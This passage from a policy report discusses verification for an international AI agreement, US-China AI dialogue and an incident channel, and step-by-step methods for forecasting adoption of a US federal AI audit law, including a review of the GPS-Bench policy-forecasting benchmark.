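Sceptics doubt that even a prompt treaty would work. Earlier controls on dangerous technology could track materials and equipment, whereas anyone can copy a trained model. Governments are likely to comply with a limit while they give up little by doing so, and to look for exceptions when breaking it offers a large advantage. A limit that prevents a disaster also delays medicines and products that voters can see, which adds to the pressure for exceptions. On this view, governments should aim for transparency at the leading developers and a society that can withstand failures, and not expect to stop development.

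Neither side thinks governments can reliably contain a model once it has spread. They disagree about whether controlling chips can prevent that spread, and for how long. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. That will become less true if algorithms keep improving quickly, which would strengthen the sceptics' case. Mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents make sense on either view and require much less consent.

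Self-interest can lead rival states to accept inspections. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring despite deep distrust. But those treaties opened government-owned weapons and sites to inspection, whereas private companies own most large AI data centres.

### The chemical industry's part in arms inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison because its inspectors enter private plants. It came into force in 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses, so governments declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, and an international body in The Hague inspects some of them. American chemical manufacturers helped negotiators design the inspections and supported the treaty when the US Senate approved it by 74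 votes to 26.

They had practical reasons to do so. The treaty restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out, so American companies could have lost sales if the Senate had rejected it. Companies had also helped work out rules for protecting their secrets, and some had hosted trial inspections. The treaty's most intrusive inspections are those that one member can demand at another's site. During these, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing everything. These rules, known as managed access, raise a_max by reducing what a visit reveals.

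Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy much of this. They could test inspections at volunteer companies' data centres before signing, and let inspected companies hide model weights and customer names. Restricting sales of advanced chips to member countries would give companies in undecided countries a reason to support joining, much as the chemical trade restrictions did.

Limits on AI would require companies and states to give up more than the ban on chemical weapons did. Chemical weapons earned the civilian industry almost nothing, so companies could support a ban without losing an important product. A limit on training would restrict what AI developers most want to build. The major powers were also ready to give up chemical weapons, whereas they expect AI to become more valuable to their armed forces. The comparison with chemical weapons therefore suits a treaty that requires only declarations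 and inspections better than one that halts development.

Inspectors also have better evidence in a chemical plant. They can test a sample for a prohibited substance, but no equivalent test shows that a model is safe or that nobody has taken a copy. Even so, chemical inspections have had serious gaps. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin in 2017. No member used its right to demand an inspection of another member in the treaty's first 25 years. The United States, a founding member, also passed a law that lets its president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

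### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The United States and China have so far agreed to discuss AI and warn each other of incidents, but they have not agreed to inspections. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

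*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both announcements. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026". The American text also called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. These differences are small, but neither text defined an incident or set a deadline for governments to report one. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said two days after the Chinese announcement that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance. He presented the bilateral talks as an addition to it.

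On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods reveals much less than sharing results, so it is easier to start with, but neither government would learn what the other's models can do.

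Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an inspector would need to see how a rival's commanders make decisions. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

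China and the United States set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Chinese-language report from Taiwan. Because the two governments' September texts differed, anyone relying on the dialogue should compare both governments' accounts of the November round.

The incident channel is the closest thing to monitoring in these talks, and it depends on domestic laws. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said that each country would first have to oblige its large AI developers to tell their own government about serious failures. The two governments could then settle how bad an incident must be before one warns the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the warnings. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

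The United States has no general federal duty of that kind. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, the US government might not learn of it for months, as in the Australian Medicare case. Passing the FRONTIER Act would help fill this gap, and China could extend its filing rules to models that companies use only internally.

Even with better laws, each government would still decide what to tell the other. The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it couldn't prove that either side was keeping to a limit. Its limited scope makes it easier to adopt, because a warning about one incident reveals far less than an inspection. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

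Other disputes could also disrupt the AI talks, which China's commerce ministry includes in the trade negotiations. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced its new limits on Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and the political changes in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations. China could respond to the next restriction by cancelling a round of AI talks, even if both governments still wanted to hear about accidents.

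Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A document naming the offices responsible for the channel and defining a reportable incident would be better evidence of progress than another announcement that the two leaders agree. Once the channel exists, the two sides could test it with a joint drill instead of waiting for an accident.

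## Estimating the chance of adoption

Even the incident channel between Washington and Beijing depends partly on what Congress is likely to pass. A forecaster can work towards a probability of adoption in six steps:

1. State the outcome and the date precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether it happened.
2. Choose a reference class, meaning a group of similar past proposals, and find its base rate, the share that succeeded.
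3. List the stages that the proposal still has to pass.
4. Estimate the chance of passing each stage, assuming that the proposal has passed the ones before it.
5. Add other routes to the same outcome, counting only the cases in which the main route fails.
6. Adjust for conditions that the earlier steps left out, such as a possible accident.

The base rate and the stage-by-stage figure are both estimates of the chance that a proposal will be adopted. If one is ten times the other, the forecaster should find out why before using either.

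### Base rates in Congress and the states

An average of 417 bills became law in each of the ten Congresses before 2019, or 3.6 per cent of those proposed, according to Gigafact's *Is the 116th Congress one of the least productive in history?* (2020). AI bills have done slightly worse. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) checked 82,967 bills from the Congresses since 2015 and found 558 about AI, of which 14, or 2.5 per cent, became law. Because so few passed, the underlying rate for AI bills could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 4 per cent.

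State legislatures pass a larger share, but the figure depends on which bills a tracker counts. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* includes every bill related to AI. FPF's *The State of State AI* (2025) includes only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) sorts 386 bills by theme.

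| Group of bills | Introduced | Passed | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills in Congress since 2015 | 558 | 14 | 2.5% | Le and colleagues |
| State AI bills, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% | MultiState |
| State AI bills, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% | MultiState |
| State bills affecting private companies' AI, 2025 | 210 | 20 | 9.5% | FPF |
| State bills on "responsible governance", to October 2025 | 114 | 44 | 38.6% | Denford and colleagues |

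The 38.6 per cent pass rate for governance bills is a poor starting point for forecasting a state audit law. Denford and colleagues suspect that those bills did well because they were routine institution-building that few people opposed. Their "transparency and trust" group is closer to monitoring. By October 2025, 15.5 per cent of the bills in that group had passed and 80 per cent were still pending.

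The closest reference class, state frontier AI bills, is very small. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) found that a handful of states had introduced bills like California's and New York's that year, and that only Illinois was about to enact one. Connecticut enacted only the whistleblower protections. By comparison, legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14.

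The federal figure of 2.5 per cent is probably too low for a proposal that could join a larger bill. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) found that more Senate bills became law inside House bills, as "hitchhikers", than on their own. Research summarised by the Center for Effective Lawmaking found that hitchhikers now outnumber bills enacted on their own in Congress as a whole. If AI bills follow that pattern and the count of 14 leaves out hitchhikers, the true rate is above 5 per cent.

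Recent Congresses have also passed fewer laws. The 2023–2024 Congress enacted 274, the lowest total recorded by the tracking site GovTrack, according to TribLive. The current Congress had enacted 101 after 534 days, Legis1 reports. Divided government may matter less than people expect. In a letter to The Washington Times, a reader used GovTrack data to put the average success rate over 26 Congresses at 5.8 per cent, and found it hardly different when one party held the presidency and both chambers. A letter is a weak source, but the claim is easy to check against GovTrack's database.

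Published rates need checking too. Congress.wiki's *Legislation Success Rates* (2026) reports that 0.05 per cent of legislation in the current Congress becomes law. That rate would mean about seven laws from the 14,757 measures the page lists, far fewer than the 101 that Legis1 counted.

### A worked example: mandatory outside audits by the end of 2027

A forecast could estimate the chance that, by 31 December 2027, a federal statute requires at least one frontier developer to undergo regular audits by an outside body. The audits could start after that date. The voluntary White House Accord wouldn't count, nor would a law that requires only incident reports, such as one based on Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which Crowell & Moring describe.

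This example forecast starts in early December 2026. The current Congress ends within weeks, and the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors still disagreed about its text in November, so the example leaves out the small chance of enactment before January. The probabilities below are illustrative judgements about the next Congress.

| Stage | Chance, given the stage before | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A House committee approves a bill with outside audits | 50% | Both parties have sponsors for audits, but they disagree about preemption |
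| The House passes it | 70% | Leaders may not schedule a vote |
| The Senate passes it | 25% | It needs 60 votes |
| It becomes law by the deadline | 60% | The president may veto it |

The chance of the main route is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.0525

or about 5 per cent. The House figure reflects how leaders choose what to bring up. In the 2015–16 Congress the House passed 773 of the 782 bills that reached the floor, according to Quorum (2016), a company that tracks legislation. But Brookings' *Vital Statistics* (2017) shows that it passed only 13.5 per cent of the bills its members introduced. The two sources count bills differently, but both suggest that getting a vote is much harder than winning it.

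Sponsors could also attach the audits to the defence bill that Congress will write in 2027. Suppose the stand-alone bill fails. There might then be a 20 per cent chance that audits get into the defence package, a 30 per cent chance that they survive the final negotiation, and an 85 per cent chance that the defence bill becomes law before the year ends. That gives 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.051. The two routes together give

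0.0525 + (1 − 0.0525) × 0.051 ≈ 0.10

The 10 per cent estimate applies if no accident in 2027 is much worse than those of July 2026. If such an accident has a 15 per cent chance of happening and would raise the chance of an audit law to 25 per cent, the final estimate is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 25, or about 12 per cent.

This estimate is more than twice the adjusted base rate of 5 per cent. The difference seems reasonable, because audits have sponsors in both parties and more than one bill could contain them. But sponsors in both parties don't justify a much bigger increase. Quorum's *115th Congress On Pace to Enact Most Bills Since 2008* (2018) reports that about 4 per cent of bills with a cosponsor from each party had passed Congress by April 2018, the highest rate at that point in a Congress for ten years.

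Small disagreements about each stage make a large difference to the final estimate. A pessimist who chose 40, 60, 15 and 45 per cent would put the chance of adoption by the main route below 2 per cent, while an optimist who chose 60, 80, 35 and 75 per cent would put it near 13 per cent. A range of 5 to 25 per cent for the whole question reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure of 12 per cent. The chance that a developer will have undergone a compulsory federal audit by the end of 2027 is close to zero, since the FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers at least a year after the first verifier gets its licence.

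### Linked stages and overlapping routes

The 60 per cent chance that the president signs the bill assumes that the Senate has already passed it. The Senate is more likely to pass the bill if the White House has come to support it, so the estimate is higher than the president's preference for light regulation might suggest. The next table separates the cases with and without White House support.

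| | White House backs the bill | White House doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this position | 20% | 80% |
| Senate passes the bill | 65% | 15% |
| President signs, if the Senate passes it | 95% | 20% |

The Senate's overall chance is 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 25 per cent, as in the example. The chance that the Senate passes the bill and the president signs it is

0.2 × 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15

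and 0.15 / 0.25 gives the 60 per cent.

A forecaster who treated the stages as independent would estimate the chance of this president signing an audit law from today's position, which gives 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 35 per cent. Multiplying that by the Senate's 25 per cent gives about 9 per cent for the last two stages instead of 15, and lowers the whole main route from about 5 per cent to 3. The forecaster has counted the White House's likely opposition twice, in the Senate and at the signature, because they ignored the evidence that Senate passage would give about the White House's position.

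Adding up the chances of each route causes the opposite error. The defence bill alone might have an 8 per cent chance of carrying audits. Perhaps 3 percentage points of that come from cases where the sponsors could have passed the stand-alone bill but used the defence bill because it was quicker. Adding the 8 per cent to the stand-alone bill's 5 per cent gives 13 per cent, which counts those cases twice. The correct total is 5 + 8 − 3 = 10 per cent.

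Rival bills that require audits need the same committee, the same Republican senators and the same president, so an obstacle that stops one will usually stop the rest. If ten such bills each had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.975^10, or 22 per cent. Because they share obstacles, that chance is only slightly higher than the chance of the likeliest bill passing.

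### What GPS-Bench shows about automated forecasts

Le and colleagues built GPS-Bench, released in September 2026, to test whether language models can predict what happens to a policy. They collected the full text of 1,233 policy instruments, including laws, bills and regulations. Human annotators coded 679 cases, recording who was involved, what each did, and whether the policy helped or harmed them. A separate model labelled another 4,235 records for training. Models are trained on policies from before 2024 and tested on later ones.

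The benchmark scores predictions of passage by balanced accuracy, which averages the forecaster's accuracy on adopted policies and its accuracy on failed ones. A forecaster that always answers "fail" scores 0.5, even if nearly every policy fails.

| What the forecaster knew | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the jurisdiction | 0.86 |
| The bill's name and summary | 0.80 |
| The name and summary, plus dated events that preceded the bill | 0.89 |

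A rule based only on jurisdiction predicted adoption better than a language model given information about the bill. The collection mixes governments that adopt most of the measures recorded for them with legislatures where most bills die, so knowing the jurisdiction is nearly enough to predict the outcome. Adding information about recent events raised the model's score by 9 points, which supports paying attention to timing, but the model still scored only 3 points above the simple rule. Models given only the titles of 329 US bills scored between 0.51 and 0.55, close to guessing.

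Even these scores may be too high. Le and colleagues found that the summaries revealed the outcome for most US bills. Their main model's training data ended in September 2021, yet it correctly answered four of six direct questions about outcomes from 2023 or later. A version with several interacting agents scored 0.96, but Le and colleagues treat that result as contaminated.

A clean test needs bills that failed after a model's training ended, and the researchers could find only three. They have saved 68 dated predictions to score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The scores will be better evidence than anything in the table if the researchers also report how well always predicting "fail" would have scored.

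The models were more useful for judging whom a policy helps or harms. A single model that considered all the stakeholders together scored 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.65 when a separate agent represented each one. In a simulated debate about the 2022 chip export controls, ten agents sent each other 270 arguments and none changed its position. A forecaster could use such a model to draft the positions that go into a stakeholder score, but it wouldn't show which opponent might change position.

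### The pilot feasibility model

An appendix to GPS-Bench describes an earlier pilot in which language models play politicians, voters, companies and security agencies. Each tries to maximise

U = αR + βP + γE + δN + εS

where R is re-election, P the party's success, E the economy, N national security and S AI safety. The Greek letters are the weights that a given actor puts on each. Safety is one of five terms and usually not the largest. Every actor reports a position from −2 to +2 and how much it cares, and another agent, playing the government, weighs them by electoral power and returns a probability of adoption.

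In the pilot, the estimated chance of adoption under ordinary conditions was 8 per cent for a frontier training licence and 18 per cent for a duty to report training runs. After an attack on a power grid, both rose to 82 per cent. In a shrinking economy, the licence stayed at 8 per cent while the reporting duty rose to 72 per cent. It makes sense that a recession would hurt the costlier rule more, but it is hard to see why it would quadruple the chance of a reporting duty. Le and colleagues say that the order of the figures matters, not their absolute values.

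They also ran five counterfactual tests, each reversing the incentive they thought had settled a real decision. All five predictions moved as expected. For a frontier AI bill that a governor had vetoed, the estimated chance of adoption rose to 82 per cent in a scenario set a week after a catastrophic AI attack. For a ban on election deepfakes that had passed, it fell to 30 per cent in a scenario where the public was unaware of the problem and compliance was expensive.

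The builders told the agents that incentives decide votes, changed the incentives, and then checked that the votes changed. Le and colleagues consider this direct evidence that the model reasons from incentives instead of remembering outcomes. The tests do make simple recall less likely, and they show that the model follows its own assumptions. But none of the altered situations ever happened, so the tests can't show that real legislators would respond in the same way or to the same extent.

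A model that badly overreacts to crises would pass all five tests. If it gave ten bills an 82 per cent chance of passing after an accident and two of them passed, its Brier score would be 0.2 × 0.18² + 0.8 × 0.82² = 0.54. The Brier score averages the squared gap between each forecast and the result (1 for passed, 0 for failed), so lower scores are better. Forecasting 5 per cent for every bill would score 0.18.

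A separate test compared the pilot's forecasts with the real outcomes of 48 decisions from 2023 to 2025. The pilot got 37 right, with a Brier score of 0.11. However, the decisions had already happened, and the models may have had access to reports about them. The scoring also treated unresolved and partly adopted measures as halfway outcomes, so any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent counted as correct for those measures. Le and colleagues now present this test as background to the benchmark rather than as a current result.

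### Common errors

The midterm exit poll combined AI with data centres and measured public opinion, so it does not show how members of Congress would vote on audits. Crowell & Moring note that voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These are stronger evidence because voters were deciding on actual rules, but the rules cover data centres, not audits. Neither result should shift the estimate for audits by more than one or two percentage points.

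All 558 AI bills in the federal base rate had been introduced, and 544 of them had not become law. A bill's introduction gets news coverage and is often mistaken for progress, but a forecaster who raises an estimate based on that rate because a senator has introduced a bill is counting the same fact twice.

Forecasts also go wrong when they consider only the legislature. Brennen reports that Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on new data centres in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. The executive can also act without a new law. If the question about audits had allowed any binding federal duty, the estimate would also have to include the chance of an agency rule.

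To estimate the effect of an accident, a forecaster should look at a list of comparable accidents rather than a single crisis. The forecaster should make the list before looking up what followed each accident, because people remember disasters that led to laws more readily than those that led only to hearings. The July 2026 incidents prompted several bills within days, but by December Congress had not enacted a general duty on frontier developers.

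Hindsight makes all these errors harder to notice. The Chip Security Act's place in the defence package now looks predictable, although the GAIN AI Act, which failed, had the stronger formal record. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down the probability, the date and their main reasons before they know the result.

### How far new evidence should move an estimate

Evidence is worth more if it would be surprising in a world where the proposal fails. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

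new odds = old odds × P(evidence | adoption) / P(evidence | no adoption)

If audits are going to become law by the end of 2027, there is perhaps a 90 per cent chance that a committee approves them first. If they aren't, there is still perhaps a 45 per cent chance that a committee approves them. Approval is twice as likely in the first case, so it doubles the odds that audits will become law. An estimate of 12 per cent, which is odds of 12 / 88 or 0.136, would rise to odds of 0.273, or 21 per cent.

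The multipliers below are judgements, roughly consistent with the worked example. Each row starts again from 12 per cent.

| New evidence | Multiply the odds by | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A poll finds large support for regulating AI | 1 to 1.1 | 12–13% |
| Another member introduces an audit bill | 1.1 | 13% |
| Obernolte and Trahan agree on a text and get a hearing | 1.5 | 17% |
| A House committee approves audits | 2 | 21% |
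| A much worse AI accident happens early in 2027 | 2.5 | 25% |
| The House passes audits | 3 | 29% |
| The White House endorses compulsory audits | 4 | 35% |
| Leaders of both chambers include audits in the final defence text | 40 | 85% |
| No committee has voted by the end of September 2027 | 0.4 | 5% |
| The president promises to veto any audit duty | 0.3 | 4% |

The rows overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply the odds by 2 for the committee and then by 3 for the House. The 3 already includes the committee's approval.

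Also, the more a forecaster expected an event, the less it changes the estimate. About 12 per cent of House bills pass the House, and 3.6 per cent of all bills become law, so when an average bill passes the House, its chance of becoming law rises from about 4 per cent to roughly 30 per cent (0.036 / 0.12). The audit estimate rises less, from 12 to 29 per cent, because it already included a 35 per cent chance of passing the House.
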